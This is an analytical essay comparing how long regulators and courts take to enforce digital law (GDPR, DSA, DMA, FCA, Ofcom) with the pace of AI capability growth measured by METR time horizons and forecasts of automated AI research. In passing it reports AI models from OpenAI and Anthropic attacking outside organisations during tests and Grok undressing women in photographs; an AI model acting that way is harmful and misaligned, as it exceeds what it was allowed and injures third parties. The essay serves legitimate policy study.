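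These figures depend heavily on the choice of dates. High-frequency trading became possible in 1998 and grew rapidly from 2005, so the lag by 2013 was either about eight years or about fifteen. For hacking, the notes start with people who tricked telephone exchanges into giving free calls in the mid-1960s. American law caught up in the mid-1980s, so the gap is closer to 20 years than 30. The sample is three technologies, all of them already controversial, and it leaves out technologies that governments regulated promptly. The lags are also measured to the first law, even if nobody enforces it.

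### Familiar concepts and advance codes

A regulator should be able to act faster on a concept that courts already know, but the dispute does not necessarily end sooner. Italy's ten-day order against ChatGPT showed how quickly a regulator can start when the law is familiar. Google's case in France concerned consent and Amazon's concerned "legitimate interest". Both concepts came from the 1995 Directive, yet Amazon's case took nearly four times as long to reach a final ruling. The British principles also had a predecessor, and the dispute over them lasted longer still.

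Requiring codes before duties take effect moves the delay to an earlier stage. Ofcom's codes account for about 17 of the 71 months between the British white paper and the first safety duties. If codes also made enforcement faster, regimes with early guidance should have shorter delays after the application date, but the table shows little sign of that. The FCA published its guidance on the Consumer Duty a year before the duty took effect and has fined nobody for breaching it. French regulators fined Google eight months after the GDPR began to apply, although the final guidelines on transparency had come out only six weeks before the application date. Early guidance may also prevent cases, which a table of fines would not show.

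How specific a duty is may matter more. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates how the largest platforms treat competitors and business customers, and most of its duties are narrower than the DSA's. According to *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* (Küsters, 2026), the duties began to apply in March 2024, and the European Commission opened five investigations that month. On 23 April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from directing customers to offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting the use of their personal data for advertising. The fines came about 13 months after the duties began, half the time the Commission needed for its first DSA fine. This is only one comparison, but the Commission enforces both laws and the companies were similar.

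### The number of regulators and their resources

The three GDPR rows help test whether enforcement takes longer with several regulators than with one. France acted alone and reached a contested fine in under eight months, while Luxembourg and Ireland had to consult other authorities and took more than three years to fine Amazon and WhatsApp. But the DSA has a single supervisor for the largest platforms, and its first fine under the risk duties may have taken almost as long as those two.

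British experience also suggests that a single regulator can be slow. FCA investigations that closed in 2023/24 had lasted 42 months on average, according to *FCA enforcement an end of term report* by the law firm HSF Kramer. Another law firm, Ashurst, puts the average at 62 months for the 101 investigations that closed between November 2024 and July 2025. The average probably rose because the FCA was clearing out old cases, not because it was working more slowly.

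Figures for finished cases can also make a regulator look fast. In Financial Planning Today's *FCA promises faster enforcement investigations*, Therese Chambers, the FCA's joint head of enforcement, contrasts the 42-month average with seven recent cases that reached a public outcome within 16 months. Her comparison leaves out unfinished cases, and HSF Kramer found that almost 60% of the FCA's open regulatory investigations had been running for more than 24 months.

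*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) makes the fullest recent argument that the EU's enforcement system is at fault. Zenner runs the office of a German member of the European Parliament, and Koomen is an independent analyst of technology and democracy. They name five causes: foreign pressure on the Commission, political bargaining inside the EU, too many regulators, too few resources, and governments that protect their national interests. They count 171 digital laws and 315 bodies at EU level with a role in carrying them out. The Commission holds a third of the mandates, but only 18 of its mandates are for enforcement, covering 12 of the laws.

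Staff shortages are the most plausible of the five causes, but they match the delays only loosely. Zenner and Koomen report that the Commission has 76% fewer people than it needs to supervise the DMA, yet the DMA produced its first fines sooner than the DSA did. National data protection authorities also differ in ways that money may not explain. In 2024, Germany issued 416 fines, Spain 281 and Italy 140, while a dozen countries issued fewer than ten each. Spain also outpaced Ireland in drafting decisions, despite a smaller budget.

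Part of the paper's case against Ireland is out of date. The paper, dated 1 September 2026, repeats a claim that the Irish authority had never completed an inquiry into Google, but later that month the authority fined Google €403 million.

### Appeals

In all three GDPR cases, about 60% to 70% of the delay came after the fine, although the total ranges from about two years to more than eight. Google's case in France took 25 months from the application date to the final judgment, and 17 of those followed the fine. For Amazon, 56 of 94 months followed the fine, and for WhatsApp, 63 of 102 so far.

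The Google Shopping case helps to separate the effect of appeals from the other causes of delay. On 27 June 2017 the Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service in search results. The ban on abusing a dominant position had been in EU law since the 1950s, and the Commission was the only regulator involved, so neither a new legal concept nor the number of authorities could have caused delay. According to PPC Land's *EU court upholds €2.4 billion fine against Google*, the General Court largely upheld the decision on 10 November 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024. The Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) confirms that the Commission essentially won in both courts, but more than seven years passed between the fine and the final judgment. Zenner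 and Koomen add that the conduct continued throughout.

Their remedy is a Digital Enforcement Agency, separate from the Commission, with fixed time limits for each stage of a case. If the agency missed a limit and did not correct this, an appeal board could set a binding completion date. They would also create a specialised chamber of the General Court to shorten queues. But companies would appeal first to the agency's board, then to the General Court and then to the Court of Justice. That is one more stage than Google had, so the new chamber would have to save considerable time to make up for the extra stage.

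Appeals explain little of the British delay, because most of it came before the banks thought it was worth suing. A small fine can delay a ruling because nobody has a reason to seek one, and a large fine leads to a long appeal.

Faster appeals would also have a downside if judges checked the authorities' decisions less thoroughly. Courts have annulled the fines on Amazon, OpenAI and the Austrian café because of how the authorities had acted, without clearing the companies of the conduct.

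### Political pressure

Zenner and Koomen argue that the Commission cannot enforce digital law impartially while it negotiates trade and security with the United States. They write that the Commission delayed its DMA decisions on Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats, and that in early 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally ordered the delay of a fine on Google that officials had already prepared. *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Bertuzzi, 2026) also cites media reports that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had lobbied to delay a separate antitrust penalty on Google.

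The European Commission (2025) wrote in a letter that its digital rules and decisions had no link to trade negotiations. Teresa Ribera, the vice-president responsible for the DMA, "categorically denied" giving in to pressure, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs implore European Commission to toughen up implementation of Digital Markets Act*. Many members of the European Parliament who questioned her blamed slow procedures and a lack of staff.

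Küsters tried to measure the effect by comparing official DMA documents from before and after Donald Trump's return to the presidency on 20 January 2025. Formal enforcement decisions fell from 1.34 a month to 0.85, a drop of 37%, while press releases rose by 42%. Multiplying the decision rates by the length of each period gives only about 14 decisions in the ten and a half months before the inauguration and about 14 in the sixteen and a half months after. Küsters acknowledges that the database is selective and that decisions may have slowed naturally once the Commission had set up the regime. The fines on Apple and Meta both came after the inauguration.

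Political pressure from Washington cannot explain most of the delays in the table. The fines on Amazon and WhatsApp had already taken more than three years by 2021, and British regulators do not answer to the Commission. Pressure could explain some of the delay under the DSA, where the risk-duty fines have so far fallen on Temu and AliExpress, both Chinese-owned, while American social networks have received only preliminary findings. But cases about illegal goods are easier to prove, so this order would be likely even without pressure. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, warns of pressure in the opposite direction, which might lead the Commission to penalise foreign companies unfairly to please protectionists at home.

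### What the fast cases had in common

The fastest law in Clifford Chance's study, a change to banks' capital requirements during the pandemic, took two months from proposal to publication in 2020. The other four Covid laws took seven to nine months, as did an amendment dealing with LIBOR, an interest rate benchmark that was about to disappear.

American regulators were faster still after the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. On 10 June, 35 days later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2010), approved rules that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% or more in the previous five. The exchanges and the brokers' own regulatory body had proposed the rules, which covered only shares in the S&P 500 index, as a pilot due to end in December.

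These measures changed existing systems. The EU laws amended financial regulations, and the American pauses extended the exchanges' market-wide "circuit breakers". Those had not been triggered on the day of the crash because they required the Dow Jones index to fall 10%, and it fell at most 9.16%. The industry had little reason to resist, because the Covid laws mostly loosened requirements and the exchanges wanted the pauses. Each change was also narrow. Traders may disagree with the 10% threshold, but no court is needed to determine whether a price has moved that much.

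None of the fast cases created a broad new duty that firms opposed, so they are weak evidence that a government could create one in five weeks during an AI emergency. Italy's order against ChatGPT comes closest to a fast measure against an unwilling company, but it also relied on powers the regulator already had. The cases were also chosen because they were fast, and a fair test would include emergencies after which governments did nothing.

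A rule adopted quickly can also take a long time to reach its final form. In September 2010 the SEC (2010) extended the pauses to about 1,000 companies and some exchange-traded funds. In May 2012 it approved a more elaborate replacement, again as a pilot, which began operating on 8 April 2013. By 2019 the exchanges had amended the plan 14 more times and extended the pilot six times (Federal Register, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment*, 2019). The plan became permanent on 11 April 2019, almost nine years after the crash (Federal Register, *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twentieth Amendment*, 2020). The main advantage of starting with a rough rule is that investors had some protection for most of that time.

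### Whether AI law has moved twice as fast

Percy, Dragicevic and two colleagues (2021) argued in *Accountability in AI* that AI was moving from general principles to regulation about twice as fast as data protection had. They worried that the speed would produce ineffective rules and crowd out alternatives such as audits and accreditation. Three of the four worked for Playtech, a gambling software company.

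The comparison by Percy and colleagues starts in 1980, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published data protection principles. The EU adopted its Data Protection Directive 15 years later. The OECD published its AI principles in 2019, and the Commission proposed the AI Act two years after that. On those dates, AI law looks more than seven times as fast. Percy and colleagues put it at "twice" as fast, apparently because the OECD came late to data protection and early to AI.

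The paper's two delays are not comparable, because one ends when a law was adopted and the other when a law was proposed. The Commission first proposed the Directive in 1990, ten years after the OECD's principles. If we count from the British robotics principles of 2011, which the paper also mentions, the AI Act's proposal took ten years too.

The claim has more support if we count to the date the rules apply. The Directive began to apply in 1998, 18 years after the OECD's principles. The AI Act's duties on high-risk uses are due to apply on 2 December 2027, about eight and a half years after the OECD's AI principles. But any time saved was saved before the Commission made its proposal. From proposal to application, those duties will take about six years and seven months, three months longer than the GDPR took, assuming the EU does not postpone them again.

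## AI progress measured over the same spans

How much a regulatory delay matters for AI depends on how much the systems change during it. The best-known measure of that change is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its first estimates in March 2025, and many forecasters now use them as a starting point.

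### How METR estimates a time horizon

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer, describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. Researchers record how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, from a few seconds to many hours. They then run the model on the same tasks and estimate how its chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which that chance reaches 50%. For example, a model that completes 80% of the tasks that take people one hour and 20% of those that take four has a horizon of about two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, which the model may finish much faster than a person would. METR's tasks test the skills needed for software engineering and research, so the horizon is weak evidence of how well a model would sell insurance or moderate posts.

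The March 2025 estimate put the horizon of the best models at about an hour, with a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at seven months, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones. Part of that speed-up came from the choice of tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though neither model had changed.

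Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The 27 hours cannot be compared directly with older figures. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Going from 12 hours to 27 in nine months would mean a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice METR's figure. The change of tasks is the most likely explanation. The best models succeeded at nearly all the tasks in the old set, which is why the interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) reported in February that most of the tasks behind its original estimates had taken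 people eight hours or less. Even after METR enlarged the set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest.

The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts, for example, raised them by 28% to 47%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the doubling time could change too.

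### Converting delays into doublings

The conversion needs only the doubling time, which is the more reliable of METR's two results. Dividing a delay by the doubling time gives the number of doublings, and raising 2 to that number gives the growth factor. An 8-month delay with a doubling time of 3.6 months gives 8 / 3.6 = 2.2 doublings, or growth of about 5 times.

The table also shows what a 27-hour horizon would become, counting 40 hours to a working week and 2,000 to a working year.

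| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | 27 hours becomes | Doubling every 7 months | 27 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.2 doublings, 5 times | 3 working weeks | 1.1 doublings, 2 times | 1½ working weeks |
| 24 months | 6.7 doublings, 100 times | 16 working months | 3.4 doublings, 11 times | 7 working weeks |
| 36 months | 10 doublings, 1,000 times | 14 working years | 5.1 doublings, 35 times | Half a working year |

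The time spans in the three rows roughly match how long it took to reach France's fine on Google, the final ruling in that case, and the fines on Amazon and WhatsApp. The two doubling times give estimates of AI progress that differ by a factor of about two over eight months and almost 30 over 36 months. So the longer a regulator takes, the harder it is to predict which AI systems its decision will apply to.

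The calculation can be checked against a real case. Italy restricted ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, and a Rome court annulled the resulting fine on 18 March 2026, just under 36 months later. METR puts the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in the month of the restriction, at about 3.5 minutes. Shortly before the annulment, it estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about 200 times as long. That multiple is between the table's 35 and 1,000 and implies a doubling roughly every four and a half months. Both estimates have such wide intervals that the true multiple could be below 100 or above 1,000.

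### Why this is a yardstick and not a forecast

Extrapolating this trend far enough gives absurd results. The WhatsApp case has been open for the eight and a half years since the GDPR began to apply. Doubling every 3.6 months over that period gives 28 doublings, which would turn 27 hours into more than four million working years. The trend will slow before it reaches that point, but nobody knows when.

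No particular horizon marks the point at which AI can replace a profession, either. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave this as a reason to stop relying on the horizon alone. They could not say what length of task would correspond to an AI that fully automates coding, or whether any finite length would. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model had used METR's horizons as its anchor.

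Testing models on tasks with checkable answers also overstates their general ability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but on coding and optimisation tasks they already usually match or beat the skilled people tested. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on several measures has clearly accelerated since 2024, but warned that the acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to verify.

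The gap looks largest in companies' own data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, both at 80% success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply that AI at those companies reliably handles jobs of about ten minutes, which seriously challenges the idea that 27 hours describes office work. But an 80% threshold is very sensitive to jobs that nobody could complete from the information given. If more than a fifth of requests are like that, no model can reach 80% at any length. Naam also had no comparable data from Anthropic.

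A longer horizon doesn't mean a proportionally greater risk, either. Grok didn't need a long horizon to undress women in photographs, since each image took one short request. A model that can do the equivalent of a week's work tidying a bank's software may pose no danger that last year's model did not. The horizon matters more for harms that take many unsupervised steps, such as breaking into another company's servers. Even for those harms, a longer horizon may not put the law further behind. The European Commission's difficulty with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic is deciding whether the AI Act's research exemption covers them, and that question would be the same if the models were ten times as capable. Likewise, phones improved a great deal while Google's appeal was pending, but that didn't change whether a pre-ticked box counted as consent.

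### The latest forecasts

The most important threshold for whether regulation can keep up is AI that does AI research, because it could speed up all later progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much. They define it as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

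METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced them most. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, summarises its main result as progress at Anthropic running at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

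Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date in several ways. They extended recent trends, in a straight line or along a curve, in measures such as models' judgement about research, staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. These simple methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their own model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. The results agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent, since most rely on data from Anthropic or on its employees' impressions. The forecasters published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted these would overturn the main conclusion.

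Their forecast dates have quickly moved earlier. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Three months later, the whole group thought 2027 likely. Either the earlier forecasts put the date too late or the group has overreacted to a single redacted report.

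### How past forecasts have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts on 24 October. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

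| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, more bullish than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, again above the average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
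| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and those forecasts underestimated progress.

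Some forecasts were accurate or overestimated progress. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) but much too low on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but he correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, an aggressive scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

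Cotra's forecast is hard to score because the measure has changed. In January she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March she considered that much too conservative. In November METR published a figure of 27 hours, which is close to her original guess but comes from harder tasks.

Recent forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it, especially in mathematics and other fields with checkable answers. That is a reason to take a 2027 date seriously, but not to expect an even earlier one, because forecasters who know this may already have corrected for it.

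### Reasons to expect slower or faster change

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, and AI progress to slow with it, before counting any help from automated research. Chips and power stations take years to build. Part of the recent speed may also be a one-off. Developers have moved much more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, and they cannot keep raising its share. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer immediately. It helps much less with choosing a research direction, where a year may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

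Kwa, a METR researcher with whom some colleagues disagree, models research as a mix of coding and other work, neither of which can substitute for the other. If the other work took half of a team's time before AI, then even if AI made coding instant, the team could at most double its output, because it would then spend all its time on the other work. The limit disappears if AI also takes over that work, as a Superhuman AI Researcher would.

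The argument for faster change is that AI has already begun to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. But adding the acceleration already measured to the 3.6-month doubling time would count some of it twice, because the models behind that trend already reflect part of it.

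AI adoption has grown more slowly than capability. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, which is still a small share, though higher than most forecasts of around 4%. For a duty such as the FCA's Consumer Duty, adoption is a better guide than the time horizon because it better reflects how many firms use AI to price policies or answer complaints. For duties on AI developers, capability matters from the day a model exists inside the company.

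### Which delays outlast the forecasts

Two spans make the comparison concrete. If AI can fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, that is 13 months from early December 2026. For a slower case, suppose the horizon grows from 27 hours to three working months, about 500 hours, which takes just over four doublings. At the old rate of one every seven months, that takes about 30 months. (At 3.6 months each, it takes 15, close to the faster case.)

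| Span | Regulatory steps that took less time | Regulatory steps that took longer |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months | Ofcom's first fine (7 months); France's fine on Google (8 months) | The first Digital Services Act fine, on X (27 months); the fines on Amazon and WhatsApp (over 3 years); every final ruling (25 months or more) |
| 30 months | The two above, plus the fine on X and the final French ruling on Google | The fines on Amazon and WhatsApp; every other final ruling (over 6 years) |

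The Digital Markets Act fines on Apple and Meta took about 13 months, roughly the length of the shorter span. Urgent orders, such as Italy's against ChatGPT, fit easily within either span. Under the faster forecast, a regulator starting today would have time to impose a fine in a clear or unusually quick case, but not to finish an appeal. Under the slower forecast, it might finish one appeal if the courts moved as fast as the French courts did, but the large cross-border cases would still be far from settled.

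The difference matters most for the AI Act, because its broadest duties apply to the most capable models. At the Commission's pace in the X case, a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would come in late 2028. That is about a year after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to have taken over AI research, and roughly half a year before the slower span ends.

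## Whether rules revised in rounds can keep pace with AI

If past cases are a guide, courts will settle what the AI Act's broadest duties mean only after developers have replaced the models in dispute. Supporters of iterative governance reply that a regulator can be useful long before a final ruling by repeatedly correcting its guidance. Whether that is fast enough depends partly on how serious the pacing problem is, and some critics think it is exaggerated.

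### The pacing problem and the replies to it

Lawmakers often write statutes as if the science will not change. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animal tests, at a time when experts thought carcinogens were rare. Later evidence suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts stopped them, and Congress did not change the rule until 1996.

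Legal procedures have also become slower. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes how American agencies must analyse costs and benefits, pass executive review and draft each rule with a possible lawsuit in mind. Courts can be slow too. In 2001 a federal appeals court judging Microsoft's conduct from six years earlier remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

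In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on the future of European AI policy, 81% of respondents thought AI was likely or very likely to outpace regulators over the next ten years. One respondent disagreed that regulation always lags behind innovation.

Some critics think the lag is useful. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, borrows the idea of a "real option" from finance, the right to invest later without any obligation to do so. Because laws are hard to repeal, a legislature can benefit from learning more before it acts. Suppose a permanent rule would cost an industry £100 million and has an even chance of preventing £300 million of harm, and otherwise prevents none. Passing it now is worth £50 million on average. Suppose also that the harm would build up evenly over ten years, and that one year would reveal whether it was real. The legislature could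 then pass the rule a year late for a net gain of £170 million if the harm was real, and drop it at no cost otherwise, so waiting is worth £85 million on average. But if all the harm would happen in the first year, waiting is worth nothing.

The argument for waiting therefore depends on the harm being slow and on later action still being possible. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes David Collingridge's "dilemma of control", the classic statement of the opposite worry. He argued that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can foresee the need, but that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow.

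Another post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most technology regulation, argues that technology cannot get ahead of society because people adopt new tools only as fast as they can adapt to them. AI's small share of work tasks at the end of 2025 gives this some support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the counterargument that much more capable systems might solve their own adoption problems, for instance by learning on the job. The post's argument also fails for harms that do not depend on adoption, such as when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked outside organisations during tests, with no customer involved.

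Dickinson and Rinehart both argue that general law already covers most of what AI does. Rinehart counts more than 500 US federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. Italy's ten-day order against ChatGPT supports their argument, but one of Dickinson's examples counts against it. In the 1980s Congress passed a law against hacking that made it an offence to exceed "authorized access" to a computer. American courts disagreed for decades about whether employees did this when they broke their employer's computer policy. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided, by six votes to three, that a police officer who searched a licence plate database for personal reasons had not exceeded authorized access. Dickinson presents the case as a warning against laws written for one technology, but the courts' disagreement came from a vague phrase, and the general standards that Dickinson prefers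 contain many vague phrases.

### The argument for rounds

The case for iterative governance rests on four premises.

1. A broad duty covers new products without rewriting.
2. Regulators can change guidance faster than parliaments can change statutes.
3. Regulators can intervene early, long before they could impose a fine.
4. Firms comply before anybody fines them.

If all four hold, firms will mostly behave well while the slow cases continue, and the delays in fines and rulings matter much less.

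The record mostly supports the premise that broad duties last as technology changes. The British fairness principle lasted through several generations of products, and the GDPR covered ChatGPT from the day it launched. A statute's scope goes out of date much faster than its duties. The EU had to add a clause on general-purpose models to the AI Act, and the Online Safety Act covers an image generator only where users share content. Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, argues that technology-neutral drafting does not work when technology keeps changing, and that the wider legal system must be able to adjust.

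Revising guidance is usually faster than legislating, but a round can still take a year or two. Ofcom's latest round of safety measures will take about eighteen and a half months from consultation to amended code. The EU took at most 13 months to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties, even though that required amending a statute. Postponing a duty is easier than adding one, however, and the EU's reform of GDPR procedure took almost two and a half years to adopt. Regulators can go faster by using speeches and newsletters, as the FSA did with Treating Customers Fairly, but then they skip the consultation that makes guidance legitimate.

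Early intervention has the best record of the four. Italy took ten days to act on ChatGPT and ten to act on DeepSeek, Ofcom wrote to X about Grok within eleven days, and the FCA now intervenes far more often than it fines. In each of the AI cases, though, the problem was already public. A regulator cannot intervene early over a model that exists only inside a company unless someone reports what the model does.

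### What firms did before the first fines

The GDPR is a good test of whether firms comply before enforcement, because researchers recorded websites before and after it began to apply. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2018) tracked 6,759 sites that were among the 500 most popular in each member state. Firms had two years to prepare, but more than 60% of the sites did not change their privacy policies in 2016 or 2017, and half updated them in May 2018, the month of the deadline. According to *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), the share of sites with a cookie consent banner rose from 38.9% to 61.9% around the same date. Firms made these changes before anyone had paid a fine, so they clearly do respond to a deadline.

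Many of the changes were superficial. The 2018 study found only 37 sites that asked for explicit consent before setting cookies. Most sites that sought consent let visitors click "OK" or look for a way to opt out under "More Options", similar to the Android screen for which the French authority later fined Google.

Deeper changes did not last. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) followed more than 27,000 websites through 2018 and counted the outside companies, such as advertising networks and audience trackers, that each site connected visitors to. A week after the GDPR began to apply, these connections had fallen by 15%, but by the end of the year they had returned to their earlier level. Connections to advertising companies fell by 24% and were still 6% down in December. The websites were also more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, which temporarily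 strengthened Google and Facebook.

The rebound doesn't prove that sites stopped complying. Connections had been growing for more than a decade, so the total might have been even higher without the GDPR, and the study had no clean control group. But the lack of enforcement probably contributed to the rebound. Authorities fined nobody in this industry until December 2020, and Johnson and colleagues conclude that the industry set its own norms until then. They note that websites' advertising revenue depended heavily on cookies, so strict compliance would have been expensive even compared with the maximum fines.

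An older EU rule on cookies had gone much the same way. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) cites a study in which 49% of sites set cookies before getting consent, and the share of sites breaking the rule did not fall over four years. Banners have since improved through iterative governance, but this took six years. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) covers 30 countries from 2018 to 2024 and finds a general trend towards more privacy, driven largely by regulators' guidance and enforcement.

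British age checks are a better result for supporters. In June 2025 several large pornography sites, including Pornhub, promised to introduce age checks before the duty began on 25 July, according to Biometric Update's *Promise from major porn sites to implement age verification*. At that point Ofcom had not yet fined anyone under the Act. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* records more than 69 million checks on 32 services between July and December, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

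Here too, age checks spread faster than they improved. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026) reports that the share of children who met a "highly effective" check when a service asked their age rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026, so more than half still met a weaker one. MLex's *UK age checks expand rapidly but child safety gaps persist, Ofcom says* (2026) reports that children were still seeing harmful content on social media and finding pornography sites with no checks.

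Firms therefore tend to comply early when a duty is specific, outsiders can see whether they have met it, and complying costs less than the likely penalty. The duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is not specific, outsiders cannot see whether a firm has met it, and the cost may be high for a company racing its competitors. Schuett and colleagues expect market incentives to push AI developers to spend too little on safety.

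### The argument against rounds

Each round of revision needs evidence, which takes time to collect. Ofcom's report on age checks covered the second half of 2025 and came out in July 2026, when its newest figures were about six months old. Consultation and drafting add more time. At the recent pace METR has measured, the time horizon of the best models would double about five times during the eighteen and a half months that Ofcom needs to turn a proposal into an amended code.

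Regulators could shorten each round, but Reuel and Undheim, who favour adaptive governance, admit that fast rounds can bring thin oversight, shallow analysis, uncertainty for firms and rules that suit the industry. They suggest outside reviews, fixed periods for analysis and consultation, and transition periods in which old and new rules both apply, among other remedies. These are sensible, but they use up much of the time that faster rounds were meant to save.

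Firms may also hold back the evidence. *Principles-Based Regulation and Emerging Technology* (2011), which proposed broad principles as an answer to the pacing problem, warned that companies would hesitate to prove their compliance if it meant revealing trade secrets. Outsiders faced a similar obstacle with METR's assessment of Anthropic, which was heavily redacted. The chapter also warned that companies would want assurance before investing millions in a product that a regulator might later judge illegal.

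The most serious objection to revising rules in rounds is that some harms cannot be repaired afterwards. Late correction works reasonably well when somebody can identify the victims, repair the damage and make a solvent firm pay for it. In the case of payment protection insurance (PPI), banks had records of their customers and paid tens of billions of pounds in redress, although years late. A chatbot that misprices insurance would cause a similar kind of harm, and a regulator could probably learn from the first few cases before revising its rules.

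Other harms are only partly reversible. X limited Grok's image tool within days of Ofcom's letter, but nobody can recall every copy of an image that people have downloaded. Quick intervention limits the number of victims, and a better code two years later protects only people who have not yet been harmed.

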